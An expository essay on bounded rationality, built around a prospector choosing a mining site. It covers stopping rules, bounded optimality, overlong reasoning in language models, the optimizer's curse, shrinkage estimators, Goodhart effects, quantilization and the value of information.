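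In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The second payment is already determined, but the agent doesn't know what it is. Each way of finding out is a new option with uncertainties of its own. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the number, or whether buying a book of algorithms would help.

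Lipman asks if this expanding list ever becomes complete. Let *U*(*O*) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and let *D* turn an uncertainty into the set of options for dealing with it, including acting at once. A complete set satisfies

$$O = D(U(O))$$

so that adding every way of thinking about the options adds nothing new. He proves that such a set always exists, although reaching it may take a sequence that continues beyond all the finite steps. The agent doesn't have to go through the sequence. It belongs to the theorist who is trying to describe what the agent sees. Once the description is complete, Lipman argues, the agent simply picks the option that looks best to it.

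This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it gives the prospector no method. Nobody could write out the complete set, and an agent that is badly wrong about its options still counts as choosing the best one it perceives. The result shows only that a theorist can consistently describe an agent as thinking for the best length of time, given its perceptions.

In practice, the stakes often shrink from one level to the next. The prospector's whole decision involves more than 1,000 grams, but his choice about the first day of study involves only about 8. If his estimates are roughly right, even a perfect answer to "should I study today?" can't be worth more than two thirds of a day's work, so he can settle it in five minutes with rough numbers. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2010) tested this kind of shortcut on programs that choose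 which measurements to take. Crude estimates of a measurement's value saved considerable computation and made the final results only slightly worse.

However, the next level isn't necessarily easy just because the stakes are smaller. Russell and Subramanian warn that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. A chess player who tried to find the ideal order for examining moves would run out of time.

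Choosing among methods can also be worth some thought. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) considers an agent who must say whether a number is prime. If knowing the answer would be worth 10 and the agent's best current method is worth only about 1, learning the answer is worth close to 9. The agent may also have a program that might be a good test for primes. Finding out whether the program is good is worth little if the agent thinks it probably isn't, which is a reason not to investigate every method one hears of.

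### Stopping rules

An agent can also end the regress by following a rule it fixed earlier. The best-known example is Simon's satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, the least it would accept, and takes the first option that reaches it.

The right level can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose Emmy's route planner takes 12 seconds to work out a delivery route, and the routes it finds are equally likely to take any time from 60 to 100 minutes. She should accept a route of *a* minutes once another try would save her, on average, no more than the 0.2 minutes it takes:

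$$\frac{(a-60)^2}{2 \times 40} = 0.2$$

This gives *a* = 64. One route in ten takes 64 minutes or less, so she searches for two minutes on average and then drives for about 62. She never has to reconsider whether to continue, because the rule already determines when she stops.

The rule fails badly if she is wrong about the routes. If roadworks mean that every route takes at least 70 minutes, she will search forever. In Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents can raise or lower their aspiration levels according to what turns out to be possible. Russell and Subramanian object more generally that, although researchers have found the best aspiration level for certain problems, Simon's work offers no general way to choose the rest of the agent's design.

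A plan is also a stopping rule. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that once you have decided to go to the shop, you don't need to think about it again unless you learn something surprising or your values change. The prospector might decide to study for one day, dig for thirty, and reconsider early only if the yield falls below a level he chose beforehand. Thinking can also spoil the action. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would probably lose her place.

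### Judging the program instead of the act

A stopping rule looks irrational if we judge each choice separately. Some day Emmy will accept a 64-minute route when the next one would have taken 60. Russell and Subramanian conclude that type II rationality, if it means finding the best deliberation for each decision, has the wrong target. They propose bounded optimality, which applies to the whole program that produces the decisions. For a machine *M*, a class of environments *E* and a measure of performance *V*, the bounded-optimal program is

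$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

where ℒ<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that *M* can run. The time a program takes to think affects its score, because the world keeps changing while it runs. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long gets no credit for being right.

At least one program can always satisfy the definition. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does as well as any. Russell and Subramanian compare the change to the one in ethics from judging single acts to judging general policies. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing PhD students, which should use the best admissions procedure even if it is neither elegant nor illuminating.

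The regress remains under bounded optimality, because the hard thinking falls to the program's designer, who is also bounded. But one design effort can benefit many decisions. An hour of design that saves one second per decision recovers that hour after 3,600 decisions. Learning can serve the same purpose. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay trained programs for the board game Hex to choose which computations to perform. Starting from UCT, the programs learned to outperform it when they could perform only a few computations.

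Spreading the work of design over many decisions doesn't help with a decision that comes up only once. The prospector can't redesign himself before he digs, and habits that are ideal for prospectors in general might be poor for his hillside. Bounded optimality is also defined only for a specified class of environments, so the best possible program for ordinary traffic can be useless after an earthquake. For an agent already facing a choice, bounded optimality works best as a test of whether following a rule of thumb would be worthwhile over all the occasions on which the rule would apply.

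### Why a single sample may be enough

People often decide after very little thought. Callaway and colleagues mention that when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5, it examined 200 million positions a second and he examined about three. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked whether thinking very briefly might be the best use of time. They modelled a decision-maker who imagines possible outcomes at random, in proportion to their probability, and picks the option most samples favour. They found that, under reasonable assumptions about how long sampling takes, making many quick decisions from very few samples can earn more than making fewer, better ones.

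For example, suppose someone has to guess repeatedly which of two answers is right, earning one point for each correct guess. The probability that the first answer is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Samples per guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample gives two thirds of the improvement that sampling can bring. If making and carrying out a guess takes ten seconds and each sample takes one second, an agent earns about 3.6 points a minute with one sample per guess and about 3.2 with three. One sample is best when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as taking a sample. Below that range, it is better to guess without sampling.

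The result depends on the agent having other decisions to turn to. Someone choosing a surgeon can't make up for a bad choice by quickly making many more. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it suits choosing a checkout queue better than choosing a mine shaft to enter, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

Vul and colleagues' work is part of a wider programme called resource rationality, or resource-rational analysis when psychologists use it to explain behaviour. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, describes its conclusions as conditional. They identify the best available way for an agent to proceed, given what it means for things to go well for the agent and the limits on what it can do. Researchers have applied the approach to eye movements in reading and to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they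 consider. An apparent bias may be worth accepting, given the time and effort needed to remove it. Amos Tversky, who did much to document such biases, wrote in 1969 that human rationality could not be definitively judged without analysing these demands on time and effort.

The main objection is that the method can explain too much. If a researcher may choose the penalty for thinking after seeing what people did, almost any behaviour will be optimal under some penalty. Simon's criticism of economics has the same basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many economists turned bounded rationality into maximisation under extra constraints and said that people behave "as if" they solved that problem. Simon wanted to know what procedure people follow, including how they search and when they stop, and a model that only fits the outcome doesn't show this.

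Resource-rational analysis can meet this objection when researchers make their predictions in advance. In the guessing example, a researcher could time how long people take to sample and act, predict how many samples they will use, and then make acting slower to see if they sample more. If they don't, that counts against the explanation. Even a successful prediction wouldn't show how people came to use a good procedure, since Icard's approach doesn't assume that they calculated it.

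### When language models think too long

The prospector's problem now arises for large language models too. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and each token, a word or piece of a word, takes time and costs money. In *Don't Overthink it* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve, Adi and Schwartz tested whether longer chains give better answers by having reasoning models attempt the same difficult mathematics problems many times. The shortest chain for a question was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest.

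They then tested a stopping rule. The model starts several attempts in parallel, stops them all as soon as the first few finish, and takes a majority vote among the finished ones. Using only the first attempt to finish matched or beat an ordinary majority vote when computation was scarce, with up to 40% fewer thinking tokens. Waiting for three attempts to finish beat the ordinary vote at every budget tested and was up to 33% faster.

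The comparison is between attempts at the same question, so harder questions don't explain why the long chains did worse. But a model may write a long chain because it has already gone wrong, and cutting that chain short wouldn't necessarily fix the answer. The evidence supports abandoning slow attempts in favour of quick ones more strongly than it supports making every attempt shorter.

An enormous amount of thinking can be worthwhile if the problem is hard enough. *From Grind to Grasp* describes how, in September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours and 130 billion tokens proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. The paper recommends comparing systems across a range of computation budgets, because one may be better with a little computation and another with a lot. A score at one budget doesn't show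 when more thinking would stop helping.

Most software has no way to judge how long to think before acting. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) traces the runaway resource use of some AI agents to the way operating systems treat a running program. The system can cap the program's memory or time, but it doesn't represent the program's goal or the value of continuing. A cap alone is a poor stopping rule because an agent with a limit of a million tokens can waste 900,000 of them on a problem it has already solved, or run out just before it reaches an answer.

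## Correcting estimates before comparing them

If the prospector simply chose the highest estimate, he would dig at site C, at 19 grams a day. That estimate is also his least reliable, with an error of 6 grams. He noticed C because its estimate was high, which could be because the site is good or because the error happened to be upward. He should therefore expect C to yield less than 19 grams a day, even if his estimates are generally as likely to be too low as too high.

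### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, every option is worth exactly zero. The agent estimates each one with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is not:

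| Number of options | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

An agent that picks the best-looking of 30 worthless options expects to gain 2 but gains nothing. The figure of 2 comes from Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal or the errors being normal. Let *x* stand for estimates and *v* for true values, let *i* be the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

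$$x_i - v_i \;\geq\; x_b - v_b$$

because *x*<sub>i</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>b</sub>, and *v*<sub>i</sub> is at most as large as *v*<sub>b</sub>. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, averages zero or more.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, since a clearly better option will usually have the highest estimate anyway. If three options are one standard error apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and its average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54. If they are two standard errors apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time, and the disappointment falls to 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which originally put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05.

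Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. If the prospector's scale reads 10% too high, all three sites look better than they are, but their ranking doesn't change. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overestimated 75% of the time, and the agent picks an overestimated one. If the errors always match, that happens only half the time, and the agent's estimate of the option it picks is right on average.

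Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

### Moving each estimate toward the average

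The prospector can correct his estimates by using what he knows about sites in general. Let *m* be the average yield of such sites and *t* the standard deviation of their yields, which for him are 10 and 3. Let *x* be his estimate for one site and *s* its error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true yield *v* is proportional to how common that yield is, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the estimate *x*. If both follow bell curves, then

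$$P(v \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2t^2} - \frac{(x-v)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak, a small change in *v* leaves the exponent unchanged, which requires (*v* − *m*)/*t*² = (*x* − *v*)/*s*². Solving for *v* gives

$$\text{posterior mean} = m + \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}\,(x - m)$$

The posterior mean is the yield he should expect on average after seeing the estimate. The fraction is the weight he gives to the estimate's distance from the average. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage.

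| Site | Estimate | Error | Weight | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| C | 19 | 6 | 0.2 | 11.8 |

B is now slightly ahead of C. If the prospector had taken his estimates at face value and dug at C for 100 days, he would have expected 1,900 grams and found 1,180 on average. At B he would have averaged 1,200.

He therefore loses only 20 grams by choosing the wrong site, but his forecast is wrong by 720 grams. The forecast matters if he has other uses for his time. Suppose someone offers him 1,500 grams to work for those 100 days instead. If he relied on his uncorrected estimates, he would refuse and lose 320 grams on average.

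### Why an ideal Bayesian needs no separate step

A perfect Bayesian never has to correct its estimates, because they are already posterior means. Picking the option with the highest posterior mean causes no disappointment on average, because the choice depends only on figures the agent already has and so tells it nothing new about the options. The prospector's raw estimates are unbiased in a different sense. Among sites that truly yield 10 grams, his estimates average 10. But he knows the estimates and not the yields when he chooses, so he needs corrected estimates, where the sites estimated at 12 grams truly yield 12 on average.

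Corrected estimates don't have the same problem as the original ones if the prior, meaning the agent's beliefs about sites in general, is right. This answers a reader of Muehlhauser's essay who objected that they would.

A bounded agent's raw estimates usually come from something less thorough than a full analysis, such as a lab test, a quick simulation or a few minutes' thought about one option. Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 consulting study used in place of an analysis that would cost millions. Such a study may leave out most of what the agent knows about similar options. The correction adds that knowledge back, using one multiplication per option.

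The formula doesn't include the number of options, although the curse gets worse as that number grows. If the prospector had surveyed 30 sites as roughly as he surveyed C, the highest estimate would average about 24 grams, which the formula would correct to about 13. Surveying more sites produces more extreme estimates, and the formula corrects extreme estimates by more grams than moderate ones.

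### When the correction changes the choice

If every option has the same prior and the same error, the correction gives every estimate the same weight, so the options stay in the same order and only the agent's expectations change. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the estimates have an error of 50. The evaluator typically overestimates the top programme by about 25%, but it still has no better choice than that programme.

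The result is very different if the estimates vary in reliability. titotal next gives half the programmes an error of 200, without changing how good they are on average. These speculative programmes rank first 93% of the time, usually wrongly. An evaluator that ignored them and funded the best-looking of the others would save nearly twice as many lives as one that always funded the top-ranked programme. Shrinkage gives the reliable estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2. The evaluator then picks a reliable programme about 90% of the time and does better than with either simpler policy.

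Selecting by a fixed standard causes the same problem as selecting by rank. If an employer hires everyone who scores above a certain mark, applicants with noisier scores are hired too often, and those who are hired are worse than their scores suggest.

It may seem that an error that is equally likely to go either way should cancel out. Suppose one site certainly yields *y* grams a day, and another yields *x* = *y* ± 10. If "± 10" describes the prospector's beliefs after he has considered everything he knows, both sites have the same expected yield and there is nothing to correct. But if *y* is only a raw estimate of the second site, with an error of 10 grams, its weight is 9/109, or about 0.08:

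| *y* | Certain site | Uncertain site, corrected | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 10.3 | Certain |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 7 | 7 | 9.8 | Uncertain |

So shrinkage isn't a general penalty for uncertainty. When both sites look worse than average, it favours the uncertain one.

### Learning the average from the estimates

The prospector knew the average and the spread of yields before he began. An agent that doesn't can work them out from the estimates themselves. Charles Stein and Willard James developed the best-known method in the 1950s and early 1960s. For *p* options whose errors are independent and all have standard deviation *s*, one version is

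$$\hat v_i = \bar x + \left(1 - \frac{(p-3)\,s^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}\right)(x_i - \bar x)$$

where *x̄* is the average of the estimates. Suppose ten sites have estimates averaging 10, each with an error of 3, and the squared distances from the average add up to 180. If the sites were identical, errors alone would bring that sum to about 81, so some of the variation is probably real. The weight is 1 − 63/180 = 0.65, and an estimate of 20 becomes 16.5.

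With four or more options, the corrected estimates have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true values are. This guarantee is useful to an agent without a trustworthy prior. But it covers only the total error, so the method can badly underestimate one exceptional site while improving the estimates for the other nine. The method also gives every option the same weight, so it rarely changes which one looks best.

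*Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman and Hunter, 2026) compares shrinkage estimators for unequal errors. One shrinks estimates toward zero, and its guarantee holds for independent errors if the squared errors add up to more than twice the largest. The prospector's squared errors are 1, 9 and 36, which add up to 46. That is less than twice 36, so he can't rely on the guarantee. With only three sites, one of them very uncertain, he has to use his experience of other sites.

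### Choosing among treatments and programmes

Companies and governments face the optimizer's curse when they test several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three questions that such a decision-maker might ask. Suppose the prospector picks a site with an estimated yield of 19 grams and a true yield of 11, when the best site yields 13. His estimate is 8 grams above what he will get and 6 above what he could have got. The 2-gram difference is his regret, the loss from picking the wrong site.

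Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with large, small and zero differences between treatments. No single method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were similar, the least biased forecasts came from cross-fitting, which picks the winner using one part of the data and measures it using another. When the differences were large, the uncorrected average did best. It also gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all, which fits the earlier result that equally reliable estimates can be ranked without correction. Splitting the data can make the choice worse, because each part contains less evidence about which treatment is best.

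Correcting the bias can also make an estimate more variable. A company with a well-tested product may then fail to detect that a new version is better and keep the old one.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) estimate the prior from data and then adjust the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. The adjustment matters because a prior that suits most experiments may be wrong for the unusual ones that managers want to launch. In simulations and tests at the company, their method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Andrews (2019) uses no prior and produces estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low once the winner is known.

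An agent can also shrink an estimate toward other evidence about the same option. In *Choosing What to Learn*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) combine a small randomised trial with observational data that may be biased by an unknown amount. They choose the trial's design and the weight on each source together, so that the result is never much worse than if they had known how large the bias could be. Applied to microfinance programmes in India, their design reduced the average squared error by about 20% compared with choosing areas at random and dividing the sample equally.

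### When to believe an extreme estimate

The normal prior treats a fabulous site as practically impossible. Suppose instead that 99 sites in 100 are ordinary, but one in 100 is on a rich vein, where yields average 40 grams with a standard deviation of 10. For an estimate with C's error of 6, the two priors give these corrections:

| Estimate | Corrected, ordinary sites only | Corrected, with rare rich veins |
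|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 30 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 39.8 |

The possibility of a rich vein makes no visible difference to C, but at 40 grams it removes nearly the whole correction, because a rich vein is a much better explanation than an enormous error at an ordinary site. Priors of this kind have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve.

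Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. If the prospector sometimes misplaces a decimal point, an estimate of 120 grams is probably a slip, and he should nearly ignore it. To judge an extreme estimate, he therefore has to ask whether extreme sites or extreme mistakes are more common. He will mostly have seen ordinary sites, which tell him little about either.

### Karnofsky's argument about charities

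Charity evaluators have argued about these corrections for years. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised donors who rank charities by rough calculations of the good done per dollar. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating website handles this problem by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

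Karnofsky also applied shrinkage to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people otherwise. Suppose the value of ordinary actions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The stranger claims that paying is worth *X*, and the claim is so rough that its error is also *X*. Its corrected value is

$$\frac{X}{X^2 + 1}$$

which is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. The more extravagant the claim, the less it counts. By contrast, a donor who gave a claim of 1,000,000 a 99.99% chance of being worthless would still value it at 100. The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the corrected value would be *X*/101, which grows without limit.

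The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that his organisation, Giving What We Can, already adjusted estimates informally. He thought Karnofsky had shown that raw estimates are poor expected values, not that maximising expected value is wrong. Ord also doubted that bell curves fit the extreme cases. Karnofsky answered that they fit better than Ord thought and that most of his argument didn't need them. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, argued more broadly that explicit calculation may be the wrong tool even if expected value is the right goal, just as nobody would explain World War II by simulating every particle on Earth.

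*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that the correction needs a prior nobody has. Few charities have a record of estimates and measured results, and many causes are new. The essay also argues that ignorance is not a probability distribution and that Karnofsky's reliance on intuition should not be called "Bayesian". It recommends looking for options that seem good under several different models, and for options whose results the donor can observe.

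The prospector's figures show how much this objection matters. Suppose he isn't sure how much yields vary between sites:

| Assumed standard deviation of yields | A | B | C | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.9 | A |
| 3 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.8 | B |
| 4 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 | C |

Any of these priors is enough to reject the forecast of 19 grams at C. But a modest disagreement about the prior changes which site ranks first, so the formula can't settle a close ranking. If he refuses to choose a prior and uses the raw estimates, he has in effect chosen one in which yields vary without limit.

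GiveWell corrects the inputs to its calculations rather than the final figures. According to its 2023 *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell multiplies the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 0.13, because the result rests on one study and seems implausibly large. It multiplies the effect of vitamin A supplements by 0.74, because the evidence for them is better. Noah Haber, who won a prize for criticising GiveWell's methods, had proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would correct most of its figures twice.

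titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's approach, because it examines each programme separately and may still favour the more uncertain one. GiveWell concedes that it can't tell whether its corrections bring it closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values.

The prospector has an advantage because he eventually finds out what a site yields. He can compare his old estimates with the results, and if each extra gram he estimated corresponded to only 0.2 extra grams in the ground, then 0.2 is the weight he needs. BRIA, a theory of bounded agents, includes a similar check on overestimation in its definition of rationality.

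### When hard searching finds the prior's mistakes

Even a prior that fits past sites well can be wrong about the options that rank highest. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now covers any measure that an agent pursues in place of what it wants. Garrabrant distinguished several versions, including regressional Goodhart, which is the optimizer's curse and occurs when the measure equals the true value plus noise. In extremal Goodhart, the measure follows the true value among ordinary options but not among extreme ones.

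With normally distributed yields and equal errors, surveying more sites always raises the winner's expected yield, though by less than it raises the winner's estimate. But under extremal Goodhart, searching harder can make the winner worse. Machine-learning systems often generate several answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. *Decision System Engineering* reports that as the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls.

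Suppose one site in 1,000 has no gold but is full of pyrite, which the prospector's test reads as 50 grams of gold a day. All his estimates have an error of 3 grams, and he has never heard of pyrite. If he surveys three sites, he has a 0.3% chance of finding a pyrite site. If he surveys 3,000, the chance is 95%. The best real site will read about 25 grams, so any pyrite site he finds will rank first. Shrinkage lowers its estimate from 50 grams to 30, which is still the highest. A prior that allows for rich veins makes this error worse, because he would then barely shrink the reading.

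If he knew about pyrite, Bayes' rule would tell him to avoid any site with such a reading. The fault is in his prior, which fails realizability because it leaves out the true explanation. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski asks whether an agent can protect itself by spreading its belief over many possible measures of value. Demski points out that a weighted average of slightly wrong measures is generally also slightly wrong. It may take a harder search to make the average fail, but the agent has no guarantee unless one of its hypotheses is right. This problem is minor for someone comparing three options but serious for an agent searching through millions.

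### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing what the prior has missed. In her method, quantilization, the agent starts with a range of options that it considers fairly safe to pick from at random. It ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction *f*, such as the top 10%.

Let *c* be the average hidden cost of an option picked at random from the whole range. No option becomes more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was before, so

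$$\text{expected hidden cost} \;\leq\; \frac{c}{f}$$

The bound holds however the costs are distributed, even if every dangerous option is near the top, as long as no hidden cost is negative.

Suppose the prospector's range is the kind of site that local miners usually dig. One in 1,000 of these has unstable ground that would destroy equipment worth 1,000 grams, and his estimates don't reflect this. The average hidden cost *c* is therefore 1 gram. If his estimates have an error of 3 and his prior is otherwise right, he can expect these results over 100 days:

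| Fraction *f* | Gain over a random site | Highest possible expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 372 g | 10 g |
| 1% | 565 g | 100 g |
| 0.1% | 714 g | 1,000 g |

Of these three, picking from the top 1% has the best guarantee, a net gain of at least 465 grams. Narrowing the choice to the top 0.1% adds only 149 grams to the gain but could add 900 grams to the hidden loss.

The guarantee depends on the starting range. If local miners often dig in unstable ground, *c* is large, and a small *f* makes the bound even larger. The bound also covers only one choice, so the possible harm adds up if the agent chooses repeatedly. An agent that picks at random from the top 1% will also usually miss the best option, even when its estimates are sound.

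The prospector doesn't need quantilization for his three sites. If they are a random sample of the sites that local miners dig, picking the best-looking of the three makes him at most three times as likely to choose any given site as he would be if he picked from all the miners' sites at random. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 3 grams.

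## When to pay for information

Once the prospector has corrected his estimates, site B is barely ahead, at 12.0 grams a day against 11.8 for A and C. But he knows some sites much better than others. The standard deviation of his corrected beliefs is 0.95 grams for A, 2.12 for B and 2.68 for C. C therefore still has about a 12% chance of yielding more than 15 grams a day, and he won't find out whether it does if he spends all 100 days at B.

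Suppose he can survey a site first. A survey takes five days and reveals the site's yield exactly. He can't dig during those days, so he forgoes about 60 grams of gold.

### What a survey is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a choice from an observation, before subtracting the observation's cost. If *e* stands for a possible result, it is

$$VOI = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) - \max_a EU(a)$$

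This works like the value of a computation before its cost, with an observation in place of a piece of thinking.

A survey of C improves the prospector's choice only if C turns out to yield more than 12 grams a day. He then digs there instead of at B and gains the difference. B is already his choice, so a survey of B helps only if it yields less than 11.8 and he can do better elsewhere. If his beliefs follow bell curves, the three surveys compare as follows:

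| Site surveyed | Chance of changing his choice | Average gain per day if it does | Expected gain per day | Net gain over 95 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 0.69 g | 0.29 g | −33 g |
| B | 46% | 1.62 g | 0.75 g | +11 g |
| C | 47% | 2.07 g | 0.97 g | +32 g |

He should survey C. A and C have the same corrected estimate, and a survey of A would change his choice about as often as a survey of C. But A's yield is probably close to 11.8 grams, so learning it exactly would rarely gain him much.

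With supplies for only 50 days, he would have 45 days left after a survey. Knowing C's yield would then gain him about 44 grams, less than the 60 he would give up by surveying, and the other surveys would do worse. No survey is worth doing unless he has supplies for at least 67 days.

He can also make a second survey depend on the result of the first. If C turns out to yield less than about 12.3 grams a day, it is worth surveying B too before he starts digging. Including this option adds 4 or 5 grams to the expected gain.

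The value of an exact survey also limits how long he should spend on a rougher one. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026), which applies the same theory to laboratory measurements, proves that more detailed information is worth at least as much as less detailed information, because an agent can ignore the extra detail. So no investigation of C alone is worth doing if it takes more than seven and a half days.

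### Good's theorem

All three surveys have a positive value before costs. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that the value of free information is never negative. Let *a*\* be the option that looks best now. Whatever the result *e*, the agent can still choose *a*\*, so

$$\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\geq\; EU(a^{*} \mid e)$$

The average of the right-hand side over all possible results is *EU*(*a*\*), the utility the agent expects if it chooses now. The average of the left-hand side is the utility it expects if it looks first. The two averages are equal only if some option is best whatever the result.

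Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. If the horses are equally likely to win, each bet loses 50 cents on average, so it is better not to bet. But suppose one horse wins three quarters of the time in rain and the other wins three quarters of the time in sunshine. Someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can back the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents.

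Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note unpublished in his lifetime, proved that free information is beneficial in expectation before Good did. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

### When looking makes things worse

Good's theorem rests on several conditions, and an embedded agent can violate all of them. The most obvious is that looking must be free. Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that looking is "free" only if it uses up no money, time or opportunities. An embedded agent draws on the same time and energy to look and to act, so its observations are rarely free. This is why a survey of A costs the prospector more than it brings.

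Looking must also leave the outcomes of the options unchanged. This can fail when others foresee that the agent will look. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem offers to let you see inside the opaque box before you choose, and she filled it after predicting whether you would accept. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see. She probably foresaw this and left the box empty. If she is right 99% of the time and you are an evidential decider, you expect $11,000 if you look and $990,000 if you refuse and take one box, so you would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

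Causal deciders can face the same problem. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which you choose between a black box and a white box, and may first check whether it is raining, which has nothing to do with the boxes. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to check, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, you become confident that she expected it, so you take the black box. Before you decide whether to check, you value taking the black box at only 50 cents.

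Information can hurt an agent even without a predictor, if someone else adapts to what the agent knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a receiver who investigates a question before hearing from a better-informed sender. In one of its games, the receiver's payoff is 1 if she starts out 50% confident of a fact. A weak test that moves her to 45% or 55%, with equal probability, lowers her average payoff to 0.875. She loses because the sender's messages depend on what she already believes. If the messages stayed the same, Good's theorem would rule out this loss.

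The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, since fatigue or brain damage might prevent it. Suppose the bettor might mix up which horse prefers rain. If she backs the wrong horse, she loses $1.25 on average. Her expected gain from hearing the forecast is therefore 25 cents minus $1.50 times the probability of a mix-up. If that probability is above one in six, she should refuse to listen, even if she would have made no mistake.

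Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure, in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has observed. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. If she finds these equally likely, she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is. She could avoid the mistake by choosing the middle of the three positions her glance left open, but she can't see well enough to know which three they are. Philosophers disagree about whether real perception works this way. If the glance made her 80% confident of the middle position, she would bet correctly.

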